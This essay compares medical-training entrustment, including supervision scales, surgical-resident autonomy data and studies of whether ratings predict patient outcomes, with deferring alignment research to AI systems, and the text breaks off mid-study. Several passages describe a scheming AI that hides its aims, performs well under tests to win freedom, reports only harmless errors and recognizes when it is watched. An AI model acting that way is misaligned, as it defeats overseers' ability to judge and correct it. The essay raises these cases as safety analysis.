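# Entrustment in medical training and professional licensing as a model for deferring to AI researchers

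## What entrustment is, and what deferring to AI would mean

Entrustment is a decision to let someone do a task with a stated, usually lower, level of supervision, and to accept the resulting risk. The term comes from medical education. Teaching hospitals have to let trainee doctors treat real patients before anyone can be sure they are ready, because trainees can't learn to work alone while constantly supervised. Surgery, aviation, nuclear power and academic science have the same problem, and each has its own rules about who may do which tasks, what tests they must pass first, and who can withdraw permission. AI companies now face a version of this problem. They use AI systems for a growing part of their research, including AI safety research, and nobody has settled how much of that work people can safely stop checking.

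### Judging ability and accepting risk

*Entrustment of the on-call senior medical resident role* (Huda, Faden and Goldszmidt, 2017) describes the night shift at two teaching hospitals in Ontario. A resident, a qualified doctor only in the second or third year of specialist training, runs internal medicine until morning. The attending physician, the senior doctor responsible for the patients, is available by telephone. Fifteen to twenty patients come in each night, most of them ill in several organ systems. The resident decides who needs a full examination, assigns cases to first-year residents and medical students, corrects their plans, and sometimes has to leave this work for an emergency on a ward. According to the study, many hospitals give residents this role without any standardized assessment of whether they can do it. The arrangement is ordinary. *Variation in Case Exposure During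 Internal Medicine Residency* reports that at the University of Toronto, no attending physician is in the hospital overnight.

Suppose an attending physician is about to go home and has to decide whether tonight's resident may admit patients alone. The decision depends partly on whether the resident can tell a sick patient from a stable one and knows what to do for each. It also depends on what would happen if she got it wrong. Leaving her alone is riskier when snow has closed the road than when the attending is ten minutes away, even though her skill is the same. An attending can therefore be quite sure of a resident's ability and still say no, or be unsure of it and say yes because help is close by.

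Cianciolo and Kegg (2013), in *Behavioral Specification of the Entrustment Process*, build their account on this distinction. In their made-up case, a 65-year-old man comes to an emergency department with abdominal pain, and the attending has never worked with the resident on duty, who is training in orthopedics. Colleagues tell him that she is professional, but they doubt that she can handle patients who arrive without a diagnosis, and he has regretted trusting residents from other specialties before. So he follows up with the patient much sooner and more thoroughly than usual. He has changed the risk while learning very little about her ability. The resident improves over the following weeks, but the attending keeps checking just as closely, and she stops trying to get more out of the rotation. Cianciolo and Kegg argue that real supervisors often behave like this. They go by years of training,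 a colleague's word or a well-presented case, and seldom by watching the trainee work.

Trusting trainees with too much can cause grave harm. CRICO (2026), the malpractice insurer of Harvard's hospitals, reports that 57 percent of cases alleging a failure to oversee trainees involved severe injury or death, compared with 45 percent of all cases in the same database. The gap does not prove that weak oversight makes injuries worse, since lawyers may be more likely to ask who was supervising when the harm is severe.

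### Trust and its three grounds

Medical educators took their idea of trust from management research. In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) define trust as the "willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of ...". The trusting party is willing because it expects the other to do something important to it, and it is willing even if it cannot monitor or control the other.

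Trust in this sense is an attitude, and it carries no risk until the attending acts on it by going home. According to Mayer and colleagues, people act on their trust in another party when that trust (T) is greater than the risk they perceive in the situation (R). The attending therefore entrusts the night to the resident when T > R, and can raise T by finding out more about the resident or lower R by staying closer.

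Three beliefs about the other party feed into T.

- **Ability** is skill within a particular domain. A gifted analyst may be hopeless with customers, so the question "do you trust them?" has no answer until someone adds what for.
- **Integrity** means that the other party keeps to principles the truster finds acceptable. Consistency alone is not enough, because a person can be consistently selfish.
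- **Benevolence** means that the other party wants to do good to the truster, apart from any profit in it.

A person can have some of these qualities and lack another. Mayer and colleagues imagine an employee whose would-be mentor has great ability and a spotless reputation but no attachment to the employee. Perhaps the employee should not confess a mistake to this person, who may use the information for the company's benefit and at the employee's expense. Benevolence also takes the longest of the three to judge. Other people can vouch for someone's integrity, but evidence of benevolence comes mostly from dealing with the person over time, and the truster may have to take the risk before getting that evidence.

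*Theoretical foundations of trust and entrustment in health professions education* (Gin, Holzhausen and colleagues, 2024) applies the model to trainees and argues that benevolence distinguishes trust from a bet. An investor or an actuary can estimate ability and integrity and put money on the result. A supervisor who trusts a trainee also believes that the trainee will approach the task with the best intentions. In a hospital, this means that supervisor and trainee both want the patient to do well and the trainee to learn.

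Trust is unnecessary when someone can watch every step and punish every lapse. People often cooperate with others they do not trust, because a powerful manager enforces the arrangement or because little is at stake. But Mayer and colleagues point out that under a strong control system, an observer may attribute a person's good conduct to the controls, and so learn little about whether the person is trustworthy.

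### What entrustment schemes have in common

The attending's decision about tonight is an ad hoc entrustment, which applies only to that case. Training programs also make summative entrustments, which are formal decisions, usually by a committee, that a trainee may do a kind of task at a given supervision level from then on. Licenses and permits in other professions have much the same elements, and most of these appear in one rule in the University of Missouri School of Medicine's *GME 03 Supervision Policy*. Each program must define the tasks for which first-year residents need direct supervision until they have demonstrated competence, as the program director defines it, in an assessment against specific criteria.

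The list of tasks sets the **scope**, meaning the tasks, settings and conditions that a permission covers. Scope matters because ability is specific to a domain. Huda and colleagues warn that residents' earlier assessments tested quite different skills from those needed to run the night shift, and may not predict how well they will run it. Direct supervision is one **supervision level** on a scale that runs from only watching to working alone and supervising others. The assessment supplies the **evidence**.

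The program director is the **decision-maker**, but having a named decision-maker does not guarantee firm decisions. Olle ten Cate, who co-wrote the chapter by Gin and colleagues, asked 329 clinical educators at workshops and conferences whether they had ever signed off a trainee without full confidence that the trainee had met critical objectives. Many remembered doing so. The sample was informal, but the respondents had an interest in assessing trainees well and were admitting to a lapse.

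The Missouri rule does not say when residents who have shown competence must show it again. Other schemes add **expiry**, so that a permission lapses unless its holder earns it again, and **revocation**, the permanent withdrawal of a permission (suspension is temporary). Residency has a mild version of both. At SIU School of Medicine (2025), the program director decides on each resident at least once a year, with input from a competency committee, and an attending can take a patient back at any moment. According to Gin and colleagues, this power to step in distinguishes entrustment from trust in general. The power fades as training ends, but airline pilots and reactor operators still face recurrent checks, which test their competence at set intervals for as long as they hold their licenses.

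### Alignment research, deference and handoff

Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend. It concerns what a system is trying to do more than how well it does it. *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, explains that an aligned system could still be too weak to succeed, or could faithfully help a swindler. Researchers test models for deception, study their inner workings, and look for training methods that produce the intended aims. The field is small. According to Transformer, about 100 researchers worked full-time on catastrophic AI risk when OpenAI introduced its first GPT model, and about 600 did by 2025.

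AI systems already do some of this work. Given a description of an experiment and a degree of supervision, they can write the code, run it and plot the results. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, has built agents that investigate new models for signs of misalignment. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the independent AI evaluator METR, examines how much difference AI now makes to a laboratory's research as a whole. METR spent 11 weeks on the question and interviewed roughly 15 employees, according to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace, and tentatively attributed 80 percent of the speed-up to AI assistance. On those figures, removing the added AI help would cut the current pace by about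 two-fifths. The estimate of the speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Checking all this work by hand is becoming impractical, partly because there is so much of it. *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, an essay from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, suggests that systems only as capable as top human experts might work more than 30 times as fast as people. If checking a piece of work takes a tenth of the time a person would need to produce it, each system working at 30 times human speed would create three hours of checking for people every hour, day and night, and a laboratory can run many copies.

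More reviewers would not solve the whole problem, because some of the most important work consists of hard-to-check tasks, whose results the people who asked for them cannot reliably judge. A reviewer can rerun code, but may not be able to tell until it is too late whether a research program on deception is heading in the right direction, or whether a new training method will still work on a far more capable model. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that even measuring what the systems can do is getting harder.

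Deference means acting on an AI system's work or judgment without checking it well enough to catch its errors. It comes in degrees. Redwood Research describes an intermediate arrangement in which people defer on some tasks and keep control of others. Control here means safeguards that would hold even if the system were working against them. In medical training terms, this arrangement is a permission with limited scope. The handoff is when AI systems take over most alignment research and the safety decisions that go with it. After a complete handoff, the safeguards would no longer hold against a hostile system, and the outcome would depend on the system itself.

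Compared with entrustment schemes for humans, the arrangements for AI researchers have large gaps. The alignment researchers Transformer interviewed knew of no public benchmark for whether a system is aligned enough to do safety research independently, and of no agreement on what "good enough" would mean. It is also unclear who should decide. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

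The hardest gap concerns benevolence. An AI system is scheming if it appears to cooperate while hiding aims its developers would reject. Such a system would have reason to do good work through every test and trial period, because good work would get it more freedom. Redwood Research treats scheming as a separate problem and mostly assumes that the first systems to receive the handoff are not scheming, but it stresses that avoiding scheming is a large part of the difficulty. Medical educators make a similar assumption about residents, and they have much better reason to make it.

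Night shifts depend heavily on that assumption. A resident can phone her supervisor, but this protects patients only if she makes the call, which she does because she wants the patient to live and knows roughly where her own competence ends. Gin and colleagues call this awareness of limits humility and regard it as a defining feature of a trustworthy trainee. Even residents who share the supervisor's goal sometimes fail to call. Huda and colleagues list worry about evaluations, the wish to be an effective team member and a heavy workload among the barriers to calling for help. A scheming AI system would not call when the call would expose it. However, a narrow scope of practice might limit the damage from a trainee who cared nothing for patients, and an outside examiner might still catch that trainee's lack of skill. For each of the human schemes, we should therefore ask which parts need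 a trainee who wants what the supervisor wants.

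## Entrustable professional activities: how doctors in training are given tasks

Competency-based medical education aims to guarantee that every graduate can practice safely alone. Programs first tried to do this by rating trainees on long lists of competencies, such as communication, professionalism and medical knowledge. Olle ten Cate, a professor of medical education in Utrecht, writes in *Entrustment as Assessment* (2016) that supervisors found these ratings hard to make. The ratings were also hard to use, because a good mark for professionalism doesn't show whether a resident can deliver a baby without help.

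In 2005 ten Cate proposed that supervisors judge whether a trainee is ready for particular pieces of work. An entrustable professional activity (EPA) is a unit of professional work that a program can hand over to a trainee who has shown the competence to do it unsupervised. Examples include "performing appendectomies" and "requesting organ donation". The idea spread through specialist training in several countries, and later to nursing, dentistry, pharmacy and veterinary medicine.

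*The recommended description of an entrustable professional activity* (ten Cate and Taylor, 2020) distinguishes competencies, which describe a person, from EPAs, which describe a job. A surgeon's steady hands and sound judgment are competencies, and taking out an appendix is an EPA. An EPA can be as small as taking a patient's temperature and entering it in the record. If a student nurse does this and nobody repeats the measurement, the hospital has entrusted her with the task. But if a medical student ranks the possible diagnoses and a supervisor always reviews the list before anyone acts on it, the exercise is useful but the hospital has not entrusted the student with anything. Likewise, a laboratory has not entrusted an AI system with writing code if an engineer rereads every line.

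A medical license covers a whole profession, which is too much for any one teacher to vouch for. Entrustable professional activities (EPAs) divide the profession into parts, and a program can grant responsibility for each part as soon as a trainee is ready for it. Some programs record each grant in a "statement of awarded responsibility", although the statement may have no legal force.

### The five supervision levels

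Each grant names a supervision level. The standard scale has five:

1. The trainee may be present and watch, but may not do the task.
2. The trainee may do the task while a supervisor is in the room.
3. The trainee may do the task with no supervisor in the room, but with one quickly available.
4. The trainee may work unsupervised.
5. The trainee may supervise more junior trainees.

Ten Cate and Taylor call supervision proactive at level 2 and reactive at level 3. A supervisor in the room can see a mistake as it happens and take over, while one down the corridor usually has to wait for a call, as the attending does on the Ontario night shift.

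Specialties have adapted the scale, so the same number can mean different levels of supervision in different specialties. American surgeons use four levels: limited participation, direct supervision, indirect supervision and practice ready. The pediatric version in *Assessment of Pediatric Residents in the United States* has five. Its level 4 still involves indirect supervision, with discussion of selected complex cases, and residents work unsupervised only at level 5.

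### Describing a task in eight parts

A title such as "managing patients with cataract" does not specify whether the permission includes surgery on children, or whether it still applies after two years away from the operating room. Ten Cate and Taylor therefore recommend a description in eight parts. The table shows all eight for cataract, a clouding of the eye's lens. The title and the risks come from their example, and the other entries illustrate what a program might write.

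| Part | Content | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Title | The task, worded as in a job description | Managing patients with cataract |
| Specification and limitations | What the permission includes and excludes | Examining the patient, agreeing on surgery, replacing the lens and following up; not children or injured eyes |
| Risks in case of failure | Harm that could follow from poor work | A torn lens capsule, a detached retina, infection inside the eye, distress, unnecessary cost |
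| Competency domains | The general competencies that matter most | Medical expertise, communication |
| Knowledge, skills, attitudes and experience | What the trainee needs before a decision | Choosing the right lens, a passed simulator test, a set number of supervised operations |
| Information sources | The kinds and amount of evidence | Observed operations, case discussions and complication records, from several supervisors |
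| Expected level and stage | When trainees should reach each supervision level | Level 3 in the third year, level 4 by the end of training |
| Expiry | How long the permission lasts without practice | One year |

The limits matter most when the technology or the setting changes. Surgeons who have taken a voluntary course in robotic surgery, or had coaching from a colleague, can use the robot wherever they see fit, because nobody has defined which operations their training covers. Similarly, a resident who handles complicated births alone in a general hospital may need direct supervision again after moving to a referral center where nearly every case is complex.

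Ten Cate added the section on risks in a later version of the template. Assessors who think only about the trainee's career tend to promote her when the evidence for failing her is thin, and a written list of the risks to patients makes it easier to say no. Supervisors can also use the list in an "entrustment-based discussion", where they ask what the trainee would do, whether she has the background knowledge, which complications she expects, and how she would handle an unusual patient. Ten Cate and Taylor suggest also asking, "what will you do when you don't know what to do?"

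Training programs have difficulty deciding how much experience to require. In gastroenterology, the customary minimum was 140 supervised colonoscopies, which are examinations of the bowel with a flexible camera. Ten Cate and Taylor cite a study in which all trainees reached a 90 percent success rate only after 500 colonoscopies. A program can reasonably require a minimum number before it considers entrusting a trainee with the procedure, but it cannot infer skill from the number alone.

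Permissions have expiry dates because unused skills fade. Directors of surgical programs report a marked decline in the skills of residents who return from one to three years of research. Ten Cate and Taylor compare the expiry date to a car warranty, which covers only so many years or miles. A doctor whose permission has lapsed can drop the task or work under supervision until colleagues trust her again. However, a training program has no power over doctors who have left it, so the date is only a warning unless a hospital or regulator enforces it.

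A hospital can enforce limits and expiry dates regardless of what the trainee wants, by not scheduling the operation. These parts of the template would therefore carry over to AI systems fairly easily. Some authors have already proposed EPAs for medical AI tools.

### Decisions for one case and decisions that last

Ten Cate and Taylor give "from now on you may always see these patients on your own" as an example of a summative decision. Such a decision needs much stronger evidence than an ad hoc decision about one patient, because the supervisor is predicting how the resident will handle patients neither of them has met.

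Ad hoc judgments supply part of this evidence. At the University of Wisconsin, faculty and residents record them on a phone app during the working day. According to Wisconsin Surgery (2026), they choose the supervision level that the resident showed on that activity. Other forms concern future supervision. On one for occupational therapists, described in *Developing an entrustable professional activity for providing health education and consultation*, teachers state how they would assign the task if they supervised the same trainee again in a similar situation.

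Summative decisions usually belong to a clinical competency committee, a group of faculty who review each trainee's file and advise the program director. Ten Cate and Taylor want the file to contain several kinds of evidence: direct observation, conversations about cases, and products of the work such as discharge letters. Tests of knowledge and simulated procedures can supplement this evidence but not replace it. The evidence should cover a representative range of patients and show consistent performance. For some activities it should also include the views of nurses, patients or peers. Removing supervision altogether requires more observations than loosening it.

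For most of the smaller activities in their clinical placements, medical students at Utrecht need only two recent satisfactory discussions and two recent satisfactory observations before they move to indirect supervision. Ten Cate and Taylor treat such numbers as guidelines, and report several cases in which committees made worse decisions because they "calculated" competence from the scores. They want experts to weigh the whole file. This lets them consider evidence that does not fit on a form, but makes the decision harder for an outsider to check.

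In the United States, these decisions are becoming part of board certification. The American Board of Surgery gives committees a worksheet for recording summative decisions based on the previous six months of assessments. From 2028, the worksheet will be part of the application for the board's qualifying exam. The American Board of Pediatrics also plans to use EPA levels to decide who may sit its exam, according to *Relationship between EPA level of supervision with their associated subcompetency milestone levels*.

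Dutch obstetricians have used formal decisions for longer. Since 2005 their residents have collected permissions for 74 activities, from performing a caesarean section to breaking bad news. *Formal Versus Informal Judgments* (2018) reports a survey of 54 program directors and interviews with 12 faculty members. Nearly all the directors liked the system, but only 41 percent agreed that a resident with every permission in the curriculum was a competent gynecologist. One interviewee compared judging competence to watching ballet, where all the dancers can perform each step but anyone can see who dances best.

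The interviewees still decided informally, case by case, who could work alone. They preferred this because they could reverse their decisions, whereas a formal permission felt permanent. Some described residents whom they did not trust with their own patients despite the residents' formal permission. Faculty also let residents work alone without checking the records. Residents in such a system can be unsure what they are allowed to do, and formal permission may have little effect on patients' care.

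### What supervisors look for in a trainee

Kennedy and colleagues (2008) watched hospital teams at work, interviewed the supervising doctors, and showed some of them videos to prompt longer discussion. They found that supervisors weighed four things before letting a trainee work independently: the trainee's knowledge and skill, awareness of their limits, conscientiousness, and truthfulness.

In *The ingredients of a rich entrustment decision*, Ten Cate and Chen (2020) combined this work with later research. They analyzed 13 publications from ten studies, most of them based on interviews, and grouped the qualities supervisors mentioned under five headings.

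- **Agency:** the trainee takes the initiative, offers plans, anticipates problems and volunteers information.
- **Reliability:** the trainee is conscientious and predictable, and follows through on tasks.
- **Integrity:** the trainee tells the truth and puts the patient's interests first.
- **Capability:** the trainee can do the task in varied circumstances, understands the wider situation and works well with others.
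- **Humility:** the trainee knows her limits, asks for help and learns from mistakes.

Four of the five conditions for trust mainly concern character, though humility also takes skill, since a trainee has to recognize that a case is beyond her before she can ask for help. The other condition, capability, was the primary one, and supervisors named more qualities under it than under any other.

Mayer and colleagues treat benevolence as a separate ground of trust, while Ten Cate and Chen place it under integrity. Ten Cate and Chen also extend benevolence to patients, so a resident who is devoted to her supervisor but careless with patients would fail the test.

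These studies show what supervisors value, or say they value, but not whether trainees with the five qualities give better care. Ten Cate and Chen also chose the studies for their influence on the field, and ten Cate had worked on some of them. Supervisors may not follow their own list. When the Dutch program directors picked the three most important factors in letting a resident work independently, only 19 percent included performance on nontechnical competencies, while 81 percent included colleagues' experience with the resident. That experience may include impressions of the resident's character.

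Character is also harder to test than skill, because a training program can examine trainees on lens selection but has to infer their honesty from months of conduct. Supervisors, for example, place more trust in trainees who report errors before anyone asks. This is sensible with residents, because admitting an error can count against them and most of them aren't carrying out a long-term deception. A scheming AI system could earn the same trust by reporting harmless errors and hiding the ones that mattered.

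### When American surgical residents reach indirect supervision

The American Board of Surgery introduced EPAs nationally in July 2023. *The Path to Independence* (Diaconescu, Kasmirski and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the first two years of data, with 186,242 short assessments of 9,966 residents in 344 programs. Of these assessments, 58,914 concern the operation itself and the rest care before and after it. The paper averages each resident's ratings for each activity, leaving out residents with only one rating for it. It then looks for the training year in which more than half of residents averaged indirect supervision or better.

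| Year of residency | Operations for which more than half reached this level |
|---|---|
| Second | Soft tissue infection (57%) |
| Third | Growths in or under the skin (78%), appendicitis (65%), breast disease (61%), abdominal wall hernia (53%), gallbladder disease (53%) |
| Fourth | Colon disease (82%), inguinal hernia (81%), thyroid and parathyroid disease (67%), renal replacement therapy (57%) |

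Residents' readiness varies by operation, which supports granting permission task by task. A third-year resident may be ready to remove an appendix with the supervisor nearby but still need the supervisor at the table for a thyroid operation. Readiness also varies among residents in the same year. About a third of the third-year residents had not reached indirect supervision for appendicitis, so promoting everyone by year of training would have been wrong for many of them.

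The American Board of Surgery's *EPA Annotated Bibliography*, which summarizes research on the board's scheme, reports that by the fifth and final year, most ratings were at the practice-ready level for 16 of the 18 surgical EPAs. These ratings are opinions about readiness and don't measure how often residents operate without their teachers or how their patients fare.

Although the totals are large, each resident has on average only about 19 assessments, for 18 activities that each have several phases. An average can also hide an uneven record, since a resident rated practice ready on one case and in need of direct supervision on the next averages out at indirect supervision. Residents also rate themselves, and in the scheme's first year they completed 58,861 assessments, slightly more than the faculty did. One study in the board's summary found that women rated themselves almost a training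 year lower than men rated themselves, while faculty ratings showed no difference between them.

### How far raters agree

Supervisors differ in how they grant independence, regardless of what the trainee does. *Behavioral Specification of the Entrustment Process* describes three styles among emergency physicians. The "loner" takes over the case, the "director" hands over only simple decisions, and the "teacher" asks questions to help the trainee notice what she has missed. Supervisors also disagree widely about how many years of training even fairly simple tasks require.

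Most faculty give different EPA ratings to residents in the same year. The American Board of Surgery takes this as a sign that faculty are judging the individual and not just the year of training. That may be right, but inconsistent raters would produce the same pattern.

There is more evidence on Milestones, an older, related system. The Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education (ACGME), which accredits American residency programs, has required Milestone ratings for every trainee since 2013. Competency committees assign the ratings twice a year. The ratings describe a resident's progress in six broad competencies, including patient care and professionalism, whereas an EPA level refers to a task.

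Milestone ratings depend heavily on where a resident trains. *Assessment in competency-based medical education for anesthesiology* summarizes a study by Ye and colleagues of 11,691 anesthesiology residents in 153 programs. Differences between programs accounted for 63 to 84 percent of the variation in residents' first ratings. In 89 percent of programs, at least one resident received the same score on all 25 items in a reporting period. A resident is seldom equally good at 25 things, so some committees probably based their scores on a general impression.

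Surgical ratings show a similar pattern. In *Evaluating the Validity and Reliability of General Surgery Milestones 2.0*, a study of 7,650 residents, the ratings for all six competencies largely reflected one underlying factor, overall competence. We can't tell from the ratings alone whether good residents are good at most things or raters let one strong impression influence their other ratings.

Defenders of entrustment accept that the judgments are subjective, but argue that they are dependable when supervisors are asked the right question and there are enough observers. Ten Cate and Chen cite research in which supervisors rated more consistently when they had to say whether they would entrust the trainee with the task, which is close to a question they already answer every day. Ten Cate and Chen are wary of turning the five qualities into a scoring form, because raters who don't understand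 the ideas behind a form will fill it in mechanically.

The case for several observers can be put in numbers. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between trainees. If one rating has reliability *r*, a standard formula gives the reliability of the average of *n* independent ratings as

*nr* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

The anesthesiology review reports that an assessment form from the University of Toronto reached a reliability of 0.70 with ten independent observations. This implies a reliability of only about 0.19 for a single observation, so one supervisor's opinion is weak evidence, though ten together are fairly good.

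The formula assumes that raters make their errors independently. Supervisors' errors are not independent if they have heard about a resident's reputation, and the Dutch survey suggests that colleagues' opinions carry great weight. Extra observers also cannot correct an error they all share. If a trainee behaved well only when watched, ten observers would all misjudge her. A scheming AI system that could recognize its tests would create the same problem.

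### Whether ratings predict how patients fare

Raters can agree with each other even when their ratings don't predict patient outcomes. *Association of ACGME Milestones With Other Performance Measures in General Surgery* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) pooled 445 results from 16 studies. Milestone ratings correlated fairly strongly with EPA ratings (r = 0.59) and moderately with scores on the exam that surgical residents take during training (r = 0.39). Their correlation with patient outcomes was −0.08, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

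The correlation with EPA ratings is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same faculty often supply both sets of ratings, and committees may consult one when they assign the other. The exam is a separate measure, so its correlation is better evidence that supervisors are detecting real differences between trainees, though much of what they detect may be differences in knowledge.

Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues (2024) compared supervisors' ratings with written exam scores in *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores*. They followed 6,898 newly trained hospital doctors through 455,120 hospital stays by Medicare patients, whose median age was 79. About 3.5 percent of the patients died within seven days. Patients of doctors in the top quarter on the certification exam were 8.0 percent less likely to die within seven days than patients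 of doctors in the bottom quarter, a difference of roughly three deaths per thousand stays. They were also 9.3 percent less likely to return to the hospital within a week.

Milestone ratings showed no such link. Patients of highly rated doctors had a death rate 2.7 percent higher than those of low-rated doctors, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The margin of error runs from 5.2 percent lower to 10.6 percent higher, so the data are consistent with a modest reduction in deaths, but not one as large as the reduction linked to high exam scores. Even the rating for medical knowledge, the quality closest to what the exam tests, predicted none of the outcomes.

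Gray and some of the co-authors had a stake in the result because they work for the American Board of Internal Medicine, which sets the exam (Medical Xpress, 2024). Exam scores also showed no link with readmission within 30 days or with length of stay. But in a sample of this size, the exam's advantage over the ratings in predicting early deaths is hard to dismiss. An outside test with the same questions for everyone revealed differences that mattered to patients and that supervisors had missed in their ratings after years of contact.

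Defenders of Milestones blame differences between programs. *Program Effects as a Source of Construct-Irrelevant Variance in ACGME Milestone Ratings* (2025) compares programs' average ratings with their residents' exam scores. Stanley Hamstra co-wrote it and also worked on the meta-analysis by Sun and colleagues. Some programs rate harshly although their residents do well on the exam, and others rate generously although theirs do poorly. A 4 from a generous program may mean less than a 3.5 from a strict one, so a study that mixes programs could miss a real link. Studies can correct for this by comparing each trainee with their program's average.

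Smith, Yamazaki and colleagues (2024), in *Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education Milestone Training Ratings*, compared the training ratings of 327 new vascular surgeons with their patients' complications in 4,213 operations to repair a weakened aorta, the body's main artery. They used only the 15 of 31 ratings that experts considered relevant to the operation. In programs with an average rating of 3.5, each extra point on a surgeon's rating was associated with half the odds of a major complication. In programs with averages of 3.75, 4.0 and 4.25, the link was not statistically significant.

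The finding applies to fewer than a quarter of the programs, because the rest had averages above 3.5. Smith and colleagues suggest that the programs with lower averages use the whole scale and resist grade inflation. That is plausible and, if true, means supervisors can spot weak surgeons when they are willing to give low marks. But the researchers proposed this explanation after seeing the result, and some of them belong to the ACGME, which runs the Milestones. The explanation needs to be tested in another specialty.

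The evidence is more consistent for how doctors treat people. *Trainee-Physician Milestones Ratings and Patient Experience Surveys in Early Unsupervised Practice* (Chen, Mylod and colleagues, 2025) matched the training ratings of 1,349 doctors, mostly family physicians, with 87,885 patient surveys from their first year of practice. For doctors rated higher on professionalism or communication, the share of patients giving the top answer was 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points higher on all six questions about the doctor's behavior. Chen and colleagues also cite earlier research linking low ratings on the same competencies to more patient complaints. Supervisors therefore seem able to detect some aspects of character that last beyond training, at least in trainees who aren't hiding them.

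The studies that Chen and colleagues review conflict on whether Milestone ratings predict clinical results. In general surgery, one study found no link between the ratings and deaths or complications. Another, which used machine learning to search for patterns across two years of ratings, found that some fourth-year ratings predicted them.

All of these outcome studies test Milestones, so the case for EPA levels depends on their correlation with Milestones and their closeness to the decisions supervisors already make. The studies also include only doctors who finished training. If committees held back the weakest residents, or gave them extra teaching until they improved, the ratings would have protected patients in a way that comparing graduates could not detect. To measure that effect, researchers would need to know how the residents who were held back would have treated patients on their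 own, and programs have good reason not to let those residents practice unsupervised.

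## Surgical residents operating without their teachers

Ratings are opinions about whether a trainee could work alone. In surgery, researchers can also study what happens when trainees do work alone, because hospitals record who operated, whether a teacher took part, and how the patient fared. At American veterans' hospitals, residents operated without a teacher's direct help about half as often in 2019 as in 2004. Surgeons disagree about whether this decline has been good for patients.

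### Halsted's model and the pressures on it

The surgeon William Halsted established the American model of residency in the late nineteenth century, on the principle that a trainee's responsibility should grow in steps. The American College of Surgeons' *The autonomy crisis* (2018) describes a modern scale for those steps. The teacher starts with "show and tell", then gives active help, then passive help, and finally only supervises. Surgeons count the last two steps as significant autonomy.

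The article argues for giving residents more autonomy and attributes its decline to several pressures, including concern for patients. In 1984 an 18-year-old named Libby Zion died in the care of two residents, and her death started a national argument about residents' hours and supervision. In 2000 the Institute of Medicine estimated that preventable errors killed 44,000 to 98,000 hospital patients a year. Later research suggested that this estimate was too high, but the report had already drawn attention to medical error. In 2003 the ACGME limited residents to an average of 80 hours a week. Many surgeons blame the limit for residents' lack of experience, perhaps wrongly. *Are Graduating Surgical Residents Ready for Practice?* (Lazar, Lin and Johnson, 2026) cites a review that found no substantial link between the limit and the number of operations residents performed.

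Financial rules and incentives also discourage attending surgeons from letting residents operate alone. Since 2002 Medicare, the federal insurance program for older Americans, has required attendings to be scrubbed for all "critical" portions of an operation. A scrubbed surgeon has washed and gowned and can reach into the wound at once. Surgeons also earn credit for each procedure, so they earn less for the same hours when operations are slow. In *Elective Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy Performed by Residents*, having a resident operate added about 13 minutes to each gallbladder removal, with no increase in major complications. An attending with five such cases in a day would lose more than an hour.

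Attendings also worry about lawsuits, since courts have held hospitals liable for errors made while a patient was in a resident's care. Closer supervision might prevent fewer of these errors than attendings expect. The American College of Surgeons cites a review of 444 malpractice claims over surgical errors. Where the problem was a lack of skill or knowledge, 58 percent of cases involved an attending with too little experience with the operation. Patients' objections may also be weaker than surgeons assume. In a survey at several hospitals, members of the public were more willing to have residents involved than faculty and administrators had predicted.

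### The decline at veterans' hospitals

The best figures come from the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals for military veterans. Kashner, Greenberg and colleagues (2023) examined 862,425 non-emergency operations in which a resident was the main surgeon, in *Patient Surgical Outcomes When Surgery Residents Are the Primary Surgeon*. The table shows the share of these operations in which the attending never scrubbed in, calculated from their yearly counts.

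| Year | Attending not scrubbed | Year | Attending not scrubbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 (from July) | 19.0% | 2012 | 13.3% |
| 2005 | 18.8% | 2013 | 12.9% |
| 2006 | 18.5% | 2014 | 12.3% |
| 2007 | 17.4% | 2015 | 12.8% |
| 2008 | 16.0% | 2016 | 24.5% |
| 2009 | 14.7% | 2017 | 11.5% |
| 2010 | 14.0% | 2018 | 10.9% |
| 2011 | 13.2% | 2019 (to September) | 9.9% |

Kashner and colleagues do not explain the jump in 2016. The total number of operations hardly changed that year, and the share returned to its earlier trend the next year, so a change in record-keeping seems more likely than residents having more independence for a single year.

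The fall was steeper in everyday general and vascular surgery. *General surgical resident operative autonomy vs patient outcomes* (Kunac, Oliver and colleagues, 2021) reports that residents at VA teaching hospitals operated without a scrubbed attending in 15 percent of cases in 2004 and 5 percent in 2019. More than half of these cases were hernia repairs. Medicare's billing rule can't be the direct cause, because VA hospitals do not bill Medicare.

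In 91 percent of the operations without a scrubbed attending that Kashner and colleagues counted, the attending was still in the operating room. In the other 9 percent, the attending was elsewhere in the surgical suite and immediately available. Most of these residents were therefore at level 2 on the standard scale of supervision, with a teacher watching, and very few had reached even level 3.

### Two studies that found no extra deaths

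Oliver, Kunac and colleagues (2022), in *Association between operative autonomy of surgical residents and patient outcomes*, used the same VA records to look for harm to patients. The study covered 1,319,020 operations from July 2004 to September 2019. Residents and attendings did 871,546 of these together, attendings did 308,724 alone, and residents did 138,750 without a scrubbed attending.

Comparing death rates directly would be unfair if residents got easier patients. Oliver and colleagues therefore used propensity score matching, which estimates from hospital records how likely each operation was to be done by a resident without a scrubbed attending. The method then pairs an operation that was done this way with one that was about as likely to be, but wasn't. The estimate accounted for the year, the type of procedure, whether the case was an emergency or needed a hospital stay, and the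 patient's age, race, sex, general health, other illnesses and ability to manage daily life.

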